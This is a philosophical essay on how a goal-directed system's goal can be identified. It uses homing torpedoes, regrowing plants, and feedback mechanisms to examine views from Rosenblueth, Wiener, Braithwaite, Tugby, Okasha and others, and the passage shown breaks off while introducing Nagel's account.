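# How Finely a Goal Must Be Specified: The Torpedo and the Developing Organism

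## The problem of one behaviour with many effects

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour is directed at some outcome, its goal. Philosophers and biologists use the term for a falcon chasing prey, a kidney regulating the water in the blood, a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and a person writing an article. They disagree about what it means for behaviour to be directed at an outcome.

The topic received the most attention in the middle of the twentieth century, when machines that corrected their own errors were spreading through industry and war, and philosophers wanted to know what such machines had in common with animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), those early accounts have lost favour and the liveliest debates now concern functions (what a heart or a feather is for), though some newer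 accounts of function build on the old ideas. One old difficulty remains, because a system that corrects its course makes a long series of later effects more likely at once, and anyone who wants to name its goal has to choose among them.

### The torpedo and the plant

The first American homing torpedoes, from the Second World War, steered themselves by the noise of ships, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of their development. Suppose one is running towards a destroyer that guards a convoy. The destroyer turns, the sound shifts, and the torpedo turns too. If the attack succeeds, the torpedo hits the hull, the warhead explodes, the destroyer sinks, some of its crew drown, and the convoy sails on with one escort fewer. The torpedo's turn made each of these events more likely.

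Steering makes a hit, a sinking and a drowning more likely by the same factor, as some invented figures show. Suppose that the torpedo would hit one time in ten without steering and seven times in ten with it, that half of all hits sink the ship, that four sinkings in five drown somebody, and that none of this happens without a hit. Steering then raises the chance of a hit from 10% to 70%, of a sinking from 5% to 35%, and of a drowning from 4% to 28%, so each becomes seven times likelier. The size of the gain in percentage points doesn't identify the goal either. It shrinks along the chain, from 60 to 30 to 24, but it is larger still for events before the hit, such as the rudder swinging over, and nobody thinks that a torpedo's goal is to move its rudder.

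The general rule is short:

P(sinking) = P(hit) × P(sinking if hit) + P(no hit) × P(sinking if no hit)

If a ship is more likely to sink after a hit than after a miss, and the torpedo's steering affects the sinking only through the hit, then steering that makes a hit more likely also makes a sinking more likely. The same holds for much later effects, including ones that nobody had in mind, such as a telegram to a sailor's parents or a wreck for divers to visit sixty years later.

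Living things also correct themselves, through growth and repair as well as movement. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), an abridged chapter from a 1945 book by the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, describes many cases. A newt that loses part of a leg regrows the missing part in its normal shape, and the regrowth then stops. A wound in a higher vertebrate closes partly because the tissue under it contracts and partly because new skin spreads over it. If an experimenter blocks one process, the other speeds up and the wound still closes on schedule.

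Suppose hail strips some of the leaves from a young annual plant, and the plant grows new ones. It later reaches its adult form, sets seed and dies, and its remains release nutrients into the soil. The regrowth made it more likely that the plant would reach its adult form, set seed and release a full-sized plant's nutrients. The plant was going to die anyway, but the regrowth made it more likely to die as an adult that had seeded rather than as a damaged seedling.

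Weapons and growing organisms are often discussed together in this literature. Researchers at Duke University, for example, list a torpedo's course towards a ship alongside a cell's migration through an embryo, then add the acorn and the oak.

### Two marks of goal-directedness

A disturbance is any event, inside or outside a system, that would prevent an outcome if the system did not adjust. Compensating behaviour is any change the system makes to offset a disturbance. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses these ideas to describe the two traditional marks of a goal-directed system, plasticity and persistence. A plastic system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. A persistent system compensates for disturbances within some range and so keeps heading towards the outcome.

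The stock example in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) is a torpedo, which has both plasticity and persistence. It finds a path to the ship whether a crew launches it from the south or the west. If the sounds of passing whales draw it off course, it returns to its path once they have gone.

Plasticity and persistence are both defined with respect to some outcome, though, as Tugby's wording makes explicit. The torpedo is plastic and persistent with respect to hitting the destroyer, and also with respect to sinking it, at least where hits usually sink ships. The plant is plastic and persistent with respect to its remains enriching the soil.

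More careful measurement does not show which effect is the goal either. Lee and McShea score persistence by how much likelier than chance a system is to move towards its goal after being deflected, and plasticity by how much a longer starting distance lengthens its path, compared with a straight line. They acknowledge that these scores cannot settle whether a system is goal-directed. The scores also cannot settle what the goal is, because the researcher has to specify it before calculating them. Lee and McShea specify the target ship, which is an object rather than an outcome. The hit and the explosion both happen where the ship is, and the sinking begins there, so a score based on movement towards that place will be the same for all three.

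The two marks may also apply to too many things. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the familiar example of a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, but hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. Even if some extra condition excluded the marble and included the torpedo and the plant, it would still be unclear what the torpedo and the plant are directed at.

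### The "final condition" of 1943

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, made the torpedo a philosophical example. According to SFI Press' *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

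"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. A goal is a "final condition" in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A clock is not purposeful by this definition, because its hands move regularly but not towards any particular final position. A gun is not intrinsically purposeful either, since a person can use it for a purpose but can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. The paper later narrows the class to behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the final state controls what the object does next.

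Several conditions could count as the final one. When the torpedo touches the hull, it stands in a definite spatial relation to the destroyer. When it explodes under the keel just as the destroyer passes, the relation is also one of time. When its fragments lie on the seabed next to the wreck, they too stand in a definite spatial relation to it. If "final" means last, the definition picks out the fragments on the seabed rather than the strike, and if it means the condition that matters, the definition is circular, because which condition matters is what it needed to explain.

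A better reading takes the final condition to be the one where the activity stops. Russell makes this the first of his rules for goal-directed activity. It works for his waterlily leaf, which grows up to the surface, spreads to its full shape there and grows no further. It also gives some reason to count the explosion, rather than the sinking, as the torpedo's goal, because the torpedo does nothing after it explodes. But a torpedo also stops when its battery runs flat, so we need an independent way to tell which stops count. Few people would accept that death is a plant's goal, but the rule implies this when applied to the whole plant, because the plant's activity as a whole stops when it dies. Russell claims only that his rules normally hold.

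Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was loose and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. A person who lifts a glass of water to the mouth chooses a purpose rather than a set of muscle contractions, and the muscles follow. But lifting the glass has several effects. It reaches the lips, the water goes down, the thirst passes, and an hour later the drinker needs a toilet. Drinkers can easily say which of these effects they were after because they had an intention and can report it, but a torpedo has no such intention.

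### The argument and three replies to it

Set out in steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. A goal-directed system has a goal, that is, an outcome at which its behaviour is directed.
2. The corrections that such a system makes promote many outcomes alike.
3. Nothing further in its behaviour selects one of these outcomes as the goal.
4. So either the system has no goal (and then, by premise 1, it was not goal-directed after all) or something outside its behaviour supplies one.

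Premise 2 is hard to deny once the arithmetic is laid out, but premise 3 is much easier to dispute. It is related to a well-known problem that the philosopher Israel Scheffler called the "difficulty of multiple goals" and that Tugby discusses at length. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits both waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird. Scheffler's cat catches nothing, though, and one could hope that a successful hunt would show what it was waiting for. The torpedo's success doesn't show which outcome on the list was its goal, because all of them came about when the ship sank with some of its crew.

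Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, agrees that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. He allows that what the system would do in other circumstances may help determine the goal, but he doesn't expect it to help much. If it does help, premise 3 is false as stated, because a system's behaviour presumably includes what it would do as well as what it has done.

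The argument also relies on the unstated premise that having a goal means having exactly one of the outcomes as the goal, under one exact description.

There are three ways to answer it. The most popular is to look for further facts that determine which effect is the goal. These might be facts about how the system would respond to other disturbances, its inner mechanism, the intentions of the people who built or launched it, what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, or what is good for it. Some of these facts lie outside the system's behaviour, so someone who gives this answer can accept the conclusion and take its second option. The drawbacks depend on which fact is chosen. An intention is itself directed at something, and Tugby points out that grounding a machine's goal in its designer's intentions explains one purposive notion by means of another. That doesn't help someone who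 hoped to explain purpose in purely mechanical terms.

Another reply gives up the unstated assumption that a goal must be determinate, meaning that there is a fact about which outcome it is and how specific a description it falls under. Perhaps the torpedo's goal is roughly to hit and wreck a ship, and there is no fact about whether that goal is the contact, the explosion or the hole in the hull. On this view the torpedo is goal-directed, and it was a mistake to demand one precise end state.

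The last reply is that the system has no goal and people merely project one onto it. Okasha takes this view seriously for three reasons. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed". The things philosophers call goal-directed work in very different ways, so knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog does not explain how a salmon finds its home stream. And many psychological studies suggest that people, from early childhood, see purpose where there is none. He does not quite settle on projection, since he thinks goals could still be real if goal-directed systems turned out to share an inner representation of their end state.

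Bedau objects to a related view, on which a plastic and persistent system has a goal if some human takes a suitable interest in the outcome. On this view, goal-directed systems could not exist without humans, and organisms that nobody ever discovers would have no goals. Nor does the marble become goal-directed because someone cares very much whether it gets back to the bottom of the bowl. These are good objections to the idea that human interest creates real goals, but they are less effective against someone who denies that there are any real goals. The interest view also has the problem that different people take an interest in different effects. The torpedo would have one goal for an admiral who is interested in the sinking of the ship and another for a mother who is interested in the drowning of her son.

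### Distance, grain and side effects

A candidate goal is any effect that the compensating behaviour makes more likely and that someone might therefore call the goal. People arguing about candidate goals often confuse three questions that need separate answers.

One is about how far along the causal chain the goal lies. The torpedo's goal could be the hit or the sinking. The sinking comes some minutes after the hit, if it comes at all, since a ship can be hit and still reach port. For the plant, the corresponding choice is among reaching adult form, setting seed, and some still later effect.

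Suppose we settle the matter of distance by taking the hit as the goal. That single event can be described as reaching a source of noise, reaching a ship or hitting a particular destroyer. These descriptions differ in grain, which is how specific a description of a goal is, and the last is the finest. The same choice arises if we take a later effect, the sinking, as the goal, because it could count as the sinking of a ship, of an enemy ship or of that destroyer. It also arises for the plant's adult form, which might mean any form that can flower, the typical form of the species or the exact shape, down to the last leaf, that this plant happened to reach.

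The explosion also kills fish. The steering made their deaths more likely, just as it made the sailors' drowning more likely, but the dead fish are not a step between the hit and the weakened convoy. A side effect is something a system brings about that is neither its goal nor a step towards it, so which effects are side effects depends on the goal. If the goal is a weaker convoy, the drownings are a side effect, since the convoy would be just as weak had everyone got into the boats, but if the goal is to kill trained sailors, the weaker convoy is the side effect. We therefore can't find the goal by ruling out side effects, because we would need to know the goal to identify them.

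In biology too, a behaviour can have effects that occur together without one causing the other. Okasha takes the example of freshwater plankton from the philosopher Larry Wright. The plankton change their depth over the day, mainly in response to light, but they probably benefit from something correlated with the light, such as avoiding predators. Okasha treats the steady light and the safety from predators as occurring together, so asking how far along a causal chain the goal lies does not help to choose between them.

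### Not knowing the goal and there being no fact about it

People may be unable to say what a system's goal is because they don't know enough, or because there is no fact to know. Suppose some people find a sealed torpedo on a beach and do not know whether it homes on ships in general or only on ships with a certain kind of engine. They could find out by opening it or by playing recordings to it in a tank. Now suppose an engineer knows every wire in the torpedo, every run it has made and every run it would make in any sea, but still cannot say whether its goal is to hit a ship or to sink it. More trials will not help her. Either the missing fact is of another kind, such as a fact about the people who launched the torpedo, or there is no such fact.

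Behaviour alone cannot show which of these situations a person is in. Tugby discusses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey whose goal is stipulated to be killing, but which regularly misses its mark and generally only wounds its victims. An observer would wrongly conclude that its goal is to wound, so there is a fact about the bird's goal that its behaviour does not reveal. Okasha makes a similar objection to Ernest Nagel, who held that a hidden program in an organism could not be what makes its behaviour goal-directed, since people recognise goal-directed behaviour without seeing any program. Okasha replies that how people recognise something is a separate question from what makes it that thing.

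Agreement about a system's goal does not prove much about whether there is a fact of the matter. Nearly everyone would say that a torpedo's goal has to do with the ship and that a plant's goal is not to feed the soil, but they may just share a habit of cutting the causal chain at the same place. Okasha thinks that it is partly a matter of convention which effect on a causal chain we call "the" function of a trait, and that the same is likely true of "the" goal. If he is right, two botanists who knew everything about a plant could name different effects as the goal of its growth without either being wrong about the plant.

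## Testing candidate goals with disturbances

Most people who disagree about a system's goal know much less than those two botanists, and an experiment might settle their disagreement. They can list the candidate goals, disturb the system, and see which outcomes its corrections preserve. Tugby describes this kind of testing in *Teleology*. The tester puts the system in different situations, watches whether it changes its behaviour in ways that still lead to the supposed goal, and confirms the result with more trials. The tester can do this without knowing much about what is inside the system.

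### Steering, hits and better pumps

Now suppose that steering raises a torpedo's chance of hitting a ship from 0.10 to 0.80, and that half of all hits sink the ship. The chance of a sinking then rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Both chances rise eightfold, so the comparison again doesn't show whether the goal is to hit the ship or to sink it.

To tell two candidate goals apart, it would help to find an actual or possible situation in which one comes about and the other does not. For example, suppose the navy fits its ships with better pumps, so that only one hit in five sinks the ship.

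| | Chance of a hit | Chance of a sinking, old pumps | Chance of a sinking, better pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| With steering | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The new pumps cut the steered torpedo's chance of sinking the ship from 0.40 to 0.16, but the torpedo still steers the same way and hits just as often. So it does not persist towards sinking the ship when the disturbance is a better set of pumps.

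Steering still makes a sinking eight times as likely, because the pumps save the same share of damaged ships whether or not the torpedo steered. A system can therefore promote an outcome without protecting it. The eightfold rise measures only promotion. To find out whether the torpedo also protects the sinking, the tester has to introduce something that could prevent it and see whether the torpedo adjusts.

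A weapon that did protect sinkings would behave differently. Imagine one with two charges, which strikes the ship, listens for its engines, and strikes again if it still hears them. Suppose the second strike always lands and each strike has a one-in-five chance of sinking the ship. A ship then survives both strikes with a chance of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and so sinks with a chance of 0.36. Since the first strike lands with a chance of 0.80, the weapon's overall chance of sinking its target is 0.80 × 0.36, or about 0.29. The second strike partly offsets the effect of the pumps. To find out whether this weapon protects the sinking or only the silence of the engines, a tester could have the captain stop the engines while the ship is still afloat. If the weapon then doesn't strike again, it was protecting the silence.

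Someone who thinks the ordinary torpedo's goal is to sink ships may call the pump test unfair, because the pumps start only after the torpedo has exploded and can no longer correct anything. The tester can instead give the torpedo a choice before it explodes, between two ships that lie at the same distance and make the same noise, one with good pumps and one with bad pumps. The torpedo will not favour the ship with bad pumps. But a gunner who wanted to sink ships would not favour it either if he knew nothing about the pumps, so a failure to compensate is weaker evidence against a goal when the system could not detect the disturbance.

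In the real war, torpedoes often hit ships without sinking them. The German T-5 torpedo homed on propeller noise, and many T-5s struck near the stern. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American operations-research report, lists 32 probable T-5 hits on antisubmarine ships. Of these, 44% sank the ship, compared with 84% of hits by other torpedoes. The report tentatively explains that damage near the stern was often local and controllable. Among merchant ships the difference was small (79% against 82%). There were few hits to compare, and the analysts could not always tell which torpedoes were acoustic. But if hits elsewhere on a warship were deadlier, a torpedo that corrected its course to secure a sinking would not have steered for the propellers, as the T-5 did, but for another part of the hull.

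### The noisemaker behind the ship

Another disturbance, a noise-making decoy, can distinguish the goal of hitting a ship from the goal of reaching a source of noise. U-boats first used acoustic torpedoes in September 1943, against two westbound convoys that, according to Legion Magazine, lost six merchant ships and three escorts in a few days. The Allies responded with decoys such as the British Foxer, a pair of noisemakers that an escort towed about 200 yards behind it. Each noisemaker had parallel pipes that banged together as water flowed between them, and it was 20 decibels louder than a ship, with about a hundred times the acoustic power. The American version, the FXR, used a single noisemaker.

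*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* describes how the Americans tested T-5s from a captured U-boat against ships towing the FXR in October 1944. The torpedoes homed on the noisemaker. When the ship made 15 knots or more, the torpedo could not overtake the noisemaker and weaved back and forth behind it. When the ship was slower, the torpedo sometimes circled in ahead of the noisemaker, which put it nearer the ship, but the noisemaker still controlled it.

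One test torpedo did hit the ship. The testers had fired it from only 11 degrees off the bow, and it ran into the ship while steering for the noisemaker. Anyone who saw that run alone would have thought the torpedo was steering for the ship.

It is less clear how well the decoys worked in battle, because the Allies learned mostly about the torpedoes that hit. Seven of the 32 antisubmarine ships were towing noisemakers when they were hit, and at least two of those hits were probably the same kind as the one in the test.

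The decoy looks like strong evidence that the torpedo's goal is to reach a loud noise, and that it hits ships because they are loud. Tugby interprets a similar case differently. He thinks that if a target's decoys lure a homing missile away, it still seems correct to say that the missile's goal was to destroy the target, which means the missile failed. If its goal was instead to reach a strong signal, it pursued the right object. Both views fit all of the American test runs. They differ on whether the noisemaker is a disturbance or a goal object, and more runs past noisemakers won't settle that.

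Lee and McShea's torpedo gets back on course after the whales have gone, but the T-5 did not compensate at all for a noisemaker that kept running. This is some evidence that the T-5's goal was the noise, and that the noisemaker was therefore not a disturbance. The evidence isn't decisive, because animals can also be fooled. A falcon will dive at a falconer's lure, and few people would conclude that its goal is to catch leather. But a falcon that finds leather in its claws may let go and look for something else, whereas a torpedo has no comparable second step.

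### Which disturbances count

A persistent system only has to compensate for disturbances within some range. Someone who thinks the torpedo's goal is to sink ships can therefore argue that the pumps fall outside that range. They can say the torpedo still persists towards sinking the ship when the ship turns or changes speed, or when a current pushes the torpedo sideways.

People who think that the goal is to hit ships also need exclusions, even though making them may look like cheating. The T-5 ran at 24½ knots, but its weaving reduced its progress towards a ship to about 19½ knots. A ship making 20 knots was therefore safe from nearly all T-5s except those coming from straight ahead. Most people would say that fast ships were outside the range, rather than infer that hitting ships was not the goal.

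The choice of which range of disturbances to consider can decide whether a system is goal-directed at all. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) denies that the marble in the bowl is persistent, because it gets stuck if someone builds barriers on the inside of the bowl. Tugby raises the possibility that the marble is persistent within a narrow range, and so is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile. They agree about how the marble behaves but disagree about which obstacles the test should include.

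Tugby notes that any fixed number of disturbances would be somewhat arbitrary, and that several theorists have replied that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. That reply is sensible when the question is whether a system is goal-directed, but it is less useful for identifying the goal, because the degree of persistence towards sinking still depends on whether the pumps are counted among the disturbances.

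Using the conditions that the system ordinarily meets as the range would avoid favouring a candidate, but it would not help the person who wanted to leave out pumps, because ships ordinarily have them. It would also make the goal depend on events far from the torpedo. Canadian researchers began work on their own noisemaker on 21 September 1943, and the navy was distributing 400 sets within days, according to Legion Magazine. By the end of the year, Allied escorts could tow noisemakers as standard equipment. If ordinary conditions fix the goal, an untouched T-5 in a German storeroom may have stopped having the goal of hitting escorts during that autumn.

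Another proposal is to count only the disturbances that the system can counteract. This excludes the pumps, but it also excludes every other disturbance that the system fails to counteract. The torpedo would then persist towards sinking against every disturbance that counts, because the ones it fails against have been excluded. Any system would pass the same test for any outcome that it sometimes protects.

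The comparison between candidate goals is fairer if we first draw up one list of disturbances, then look at those that threaten only one candidate. A turn by the destroyer threatens both the hit and the sinking, so the torpedo's response to it is equally good evidence for both goals. Pumps threaten only the sinking, and the torpedo does not respond to them. If the torpedo never offsets a disturbance that threatens only the sinking, we can explain all its corrections without mentioning the sinking.

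This method is principled, but it tends to push the goal back towards the start of the causal chain. Allied engineers worked on nets and other barriers that would set off the torpedo before it reached the ship, though the navy never issued them. A net can prevent the hit, but the torpedo does not steer around it and still heads towards the ship. The reasoning that ruled out sinking the ship as the goal therefore rules out hitting it too, and the goal becomes something like heading for the loudest noise.

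The method does not identify a particular rudder position as the torpedo's goal, because the torpedo swings the rudder to whichever side will bring the noise ahead. Many people will find heading for a noise an odd goal for a weapon, perhaps because they are thinking of what its makers and users wanted from it. Disturbing the torpedo cannot reveal that kind of fact.

### Braithwaite's plasticity and Scheffler's cat

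In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defines plasticity in terms of a system's initial state and its "field conditions", the outside circumstances that affect what happens next. Together these determine a chain of events, which may or may not lead to the goal, Γ. He calls the sets of field conditions that would lead to Γ the variancy. Behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if the variancy has more than one member, so that the system would reach Γ in various circumstances.

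A torpedo's variancy for sinking a ship is smaller than its variancy for hitting one. Every set of conditions in which the torpedo sinks a ship is also one in which it hits the ship, but a ship with good pumps can stay afloat after a hit.

The size of an outcome's variancy, though, helps identify the goal only when the outcome would have failed in many of those field conditions without an adjustment. A torpedo launched in mid-Atlantic will end up somewhere in the Atlantic under practically any field conditions. Even if this outcome has the largest variancy, persistence rules it out as the goal, because the torpedo needs no corrections to end up there.

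The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised a problem about counting the conditions. Kodaj illustrates it with a defective rat that can find the food in a maze from one starting point but wanders aimlessly from all the others. Moving a single molecule at that starting point technically creates a second starting condition from which the rat finds the food. If we count enough of these variants, the rat appears extremely plastic. Kodaj replies that we must describe the starting conditions and the end state at the same level of detail. This solves the problem for the rat, since someone who counts "reaching the food" as one outcome should also count all the molecular variants as one start. But it does not tell us which level of detail to use, and people who disagree about a torpedo may disagree about that. Destroyers and noisemakers are the same sort of end if the end is described as reaching a loud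 object, but not if it is described as reaching a ship.

Scheffler raised two further difficulties. One is goal failure. Braithwaite's account relies on chains that reach the goal, but plenty of behaviour, like that of Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, never does. Machines can fail just as persistently. A T-5 chasing a noisemaker at 15 knots corrects its course repeatedly without ever getting there, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already mentioned in 1943 machines whose feedback makes them overshoot the target every time.

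Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the goal come about, but he would then face the difficulty of multiple goals. Observing more crouching would not help, since a cat waiting for a bird might crouch in the same way.

### What the cat would have done

Woodfield (1976), though not himself defending Braithwaite's kind of theory, considered how Braithwaite could repair it by appealing to what the system would have done in other circumstances. On this analysis, catching a mouse was the cat's goal even though no mouse came out, because if one had, the cat would have chased it, kept after it when it dodged, and caught it. Separating cases already rely on such counterfactuals, since a torpedo that never met a noisemaker would still have followed one if it had.

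Tugby argues that such analyses run into counterexamples that philosophers already know from the study of dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. The statement "it would break if struck" can be false of something fragile and true of something that isn't.

Suppose the cat's owner will put down some salmon, which the cat much prefers, as soon as a mouse appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse, so the counterfactual is false even though the cat is now waiting for a mouse. Philosophers call this sort of interference a fink, after an imaginary device that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. For dispositions, David Lewis proposed requiring that the thing's relevant inner properties stay the same for long enough. Similarly, for the cat, we can ask what it would do if a mouse appeared and the physical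 and psychological basis of its crouching lasted until the end of the chase.

Lewis's condition does not help with interference from outside. Boron rods can stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium's disposition to react. Tugby makes a similar point about goals by adapting Ehring's bird of prey. If the bird's victims cast strange shadows that disorientated it, it would fail to kill them even though nothing inside it had changed. The towed noisemaker is another example if the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, because the torpedo works properly and still goes to the wrong place.

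The counterfactual can also be true when the goal is absent. Scheffler pointed out that a cat crouching at a mousehole would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared. The simple analysis therefore implies that the cat has the goal of getting cream.

In his version, Woodfield tries to exclude interference by asking what would have happened if there had been no obstacles. Tugby replies that we then need to know what an obstacle is. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, because there may be infinitely many. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the analysis amounts to the claim that the outcome would have occurred unless something had prevented it, which is true of every outcome.

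The earlier problem with the pumps recurs here. The torpedo would have sunk the ship without obstacles such as a good set of pumps, and it would have drowned the whole crew without obstacles such as lifeboats. If obstacles are defined this broadly, every effect on the list passes the test.

In *Teleology*, Tugby tries two other ways of restricting the circumstances. A dog shut in a cave paws at the door to get out, but it is freezing outside, and if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and stay in. We could require that the dog's goal does not change when the door opens, but the analysis was supposed to explain goals without mentioning them. Or we could ask what the dog would do in ideal conditions, but we seem to need to know the dog's goal before we can say which conditions are ideal for it.

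David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have more recently proposed that, to have a disposition, a thing need only respond in a suitable proportion of cases. That would fit a torpedo that hits in 80% of its runs. But whether 80% is suitable and 16% is not depends on which runs are counted, so the range must still be chosen. Tugby mentions that critics have found a danger of triviality in this proposal too.

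The cream is a good objection to the simple counterfactual, but a tester can also block the mouse hole and remove the smell of mice. If the cat then stops crouching there, its crouching depended on signs of a mouse, and its liking for cream is a separate matter. This result gives a reason to prefer the mouse to the cream as the cat's goal, though it doesn't define what a goal is.

Several of the counterexamples also stipulate what the goal is and then show that the counterfactuals give the wrong answer. The stipulation is easy to accept for a cat or a person, because almost everyone thinks cats and people can want things they would fail to pursue, but it is harder to accept for a torpedo. Someone who doubts that a torpedo's goal is anything more than what it would do can reject the stipulation and say that a torpedo that would always follow a noisemaker has no separate goal of hitting the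 ship.

Even if all the objections succeed, they count only against using counterfactuals to define goals, not against using them as evidence about goals. Tugby accepts that patterns of behaviour and counterfactual truths may be evidence of goal-directedness. He asks whether the counterfactuals are true because of the goal or the goal exists because of the counterfactuals. He prefers the idea that many goal-directed systems have real powers, which are directed at an outcome whether or not it ever comes about. If a torpedo has such a power, there may well be a fact about whether it is a power to hit ships or to sink them. But to find out which, an engineer would still have to test the torpedo with disturbances such as pumps and noisemakers.

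### Candidates that never come apart

A disturbance test can compare two candidate goals only if one can occur without the other. Kodaj discusses a case where this seems impossible. He presents Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals as a problem about events that always accompany the goal, which makes it closer to the torpedo's problem than the cat's empty mousehole is. Suppose that a rat always touches its food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. Any behaviour that is plastic and persistent with respect to eating will also be so with respect to touching the food and defecating.

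Kodaj answers that touching the food is plausibly part of the goal. Defecating is a distinct event, and an experimenter could prevent it while letting the rat eat. The same reply works for many effects of a torpedo. Even if every ship that a torpedo had ever hit had sunk, an engineer could still build one that stayed afloat after a hit.

Some effects accompany an outcome by natural law, so no experimenter can prevent them. For example, Kodaj mentions that the rat's heart beats while it eats and that the food exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the rat. He sets these effects aside as background conditions, since a living rat's heart always beats and objects always pull on it. He adds that the precise solution is far from obvious, but that theories of causation and dispositions face the same problem. When a fragile wine glass breaks, its fragments pull on each other very slightly, but hardly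 anyone thinks this undermines the idea of fragility.

Some inseparable effects, however, are not part of the background. When a torpedo explodes, a pressure wave spreads through the water. The wave depends on what the torpedo does, because if the torpedo misses and its battery runs flat, there is no explosion and no wave. But the warhead can't explode under water without producing a wave. Anything that would prevent the explosion would also prevent the wave, and any correction that makes the explosion more likely makes the wave more likely too.

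The wave might be part of the explosion, as touching the food is part of eating, but that depends on how we decide to divide up events, and the torpedo's behaviour gives no reason to decide either way. Two people who disagreed about whether the goal was the explosion or the wave could therefore agree about the result of every possible run. If one of them is right, it must be because of something other than which outcomes the torpedo protects.

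## Looking for the goal in the steering mechanism

People who disagree about the explosion and the pressure wave could open up the torpedo. Its behaviour is compatible with many goals, but it has only one steering mechanism, and perhaps the design of that mechanism shows which goal is right.

### How a torpedo follows a sound

Real designs vary, but a simple sound-homing torpedo has two underwater microphones (hydrophones), one on each side of its nose. The nose partly blocks sound from the far side, so a ship off to the right is louder in the right hydrophone. A circuit subtracts one signal from the other, and a motor turns the rudder by an amount that depends on the result:

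rudder angle to the right = k × (R − L)

R and L are the strengths of the right and left signals, and k sets how sharply the torpedo steers. If R is 12, L is 8 and k is 2 degrees per unit, the rudder moves 8 degrees to the right. As the nose swings towards the ship, the difference between the signals shrinks, and when both reach 10 the rudder is straight again. If the torpedo swings too far, L becomes larger than R and the rudder moves to the left.

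This is negative feedback. The torpedo's heading affects the difference between the signals, and the torpedo responds to any difference by turning in the direction that reduces it.

The torpedo's goal could be to reach the ship, to reach the source of the noise, or just to make the two signals equal. A towed noisemaker can distinguish the first two goals because it puts the source of the noise away from the ship. An engineer can distinguish the last two on a workbench by disconnecting the hydrophones and feeding a current into each side of the circuit. If the two currents are equal, the rudder stays straight, although there is no noise. If she increases the current on the right, the rudder moves right and stays there until she makes the currents equal again. The circuit responds to a difference between the signals, whatever causes it.

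Still, equal signals would be a strange goal, because a torpedo in a silent sea has them from the start. A torpedo running directly away from a ship also has equal signals, but it won't keep that heading. The slightest swing makes one side louder, and the torpedo turns towards that side until the noise is ahead. It therefore returns to equal signals with the noise in front, and nobody could work that out from the circuit without also knowing how the sound changes as the torpedo turns.

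### The pull towards the nearest effect

Zero current at the rudder motor is a nearer candidate for the goal than equal signals. Suppose a fault adds a small constant current between the subtracting circuit and the motor. The rudder will now be straight only when the signals differ by just enough to cancel the fault. The mechanism reduces the motor current to zero, which in a torpedo without the fault happens to coincide with equal signals. The argument that moved the goal from the ship to the noise, and from the noise to the signals, now moves it to the motor current.

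As in the disturbance tests, each step moves the goal back past something that the torpedo does not correct for. Something can always go wrong between a sensor and the thing it senses, so the effect nearer the sensor always counts as the goal.

Other feedback devices have the same problem. A thermostat in a patch of sunlight switches the heating off while the rest of the room is cold. If the mechanism determines the goal, every thermostat's goal is to warm its own sensor, not the room. A sailor who steers for a lighthouse corrects her course by the light that falls on her retinas. Good enough goggles could fool her, but few people would conclude that her goal is a pattern of light on her retinas.

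If a machine's goal is its nearest effect, two torpedoes that both chase ships can have no goal in common. One sends out pulses of sound and steers by the echoes, while the other only listens. Both follow when the ship turns, but they do it by reducing different signals. This is a problem even for someone who accepts the nearest effect as a machine's goal and says that it sounds odd only because we know what people use thermostats for. A captain who wants to know what either torpedo will do near his ship is helped more by "it heads for ships" than by two circuit diagrams. This is a good reason to describe the goal as something outside the torpedo, but it doesn't settle how far outside, because "it sinks ships" is also useful to the captain.

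Examining the mechanism is better for ruling out possible goals than for identifying the actual one. An engineer who finds no part that registers whether a ship is afloat can conclude that no steering correction depended on that. This explains why the pumps didn't affect the torpedo's course.

Feedback may also be less common in living things than in machines. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* reports that the biologist doubted that feedback or any other machine theory could explain how an embryo recovers from damage or how a wound heals. He attributed these abilities, at least in general outline, to organisms being open systems, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. If he was right, some goal-directed systems have no comparing part to inspect.

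### Nagel's independent variables

An account that covers kidneys, torpedoes and steam engines can't rely on one kind of circuit, so Ernest Nagel looked for a more abstract feature of how such systems are organised. On his account, a goal-directed system has a goal state that depends on several variables. When a change in one variable threatens the goal state, others change to compensate.

Bedau uses a simplified version of Nagel's example, the water in a mammal's blood. The goal state is blood that is about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If drinking adds 5 units of water, the kidneys might remove 3 extra units while the muscles release 2 fewer, which returns the total to its original level.

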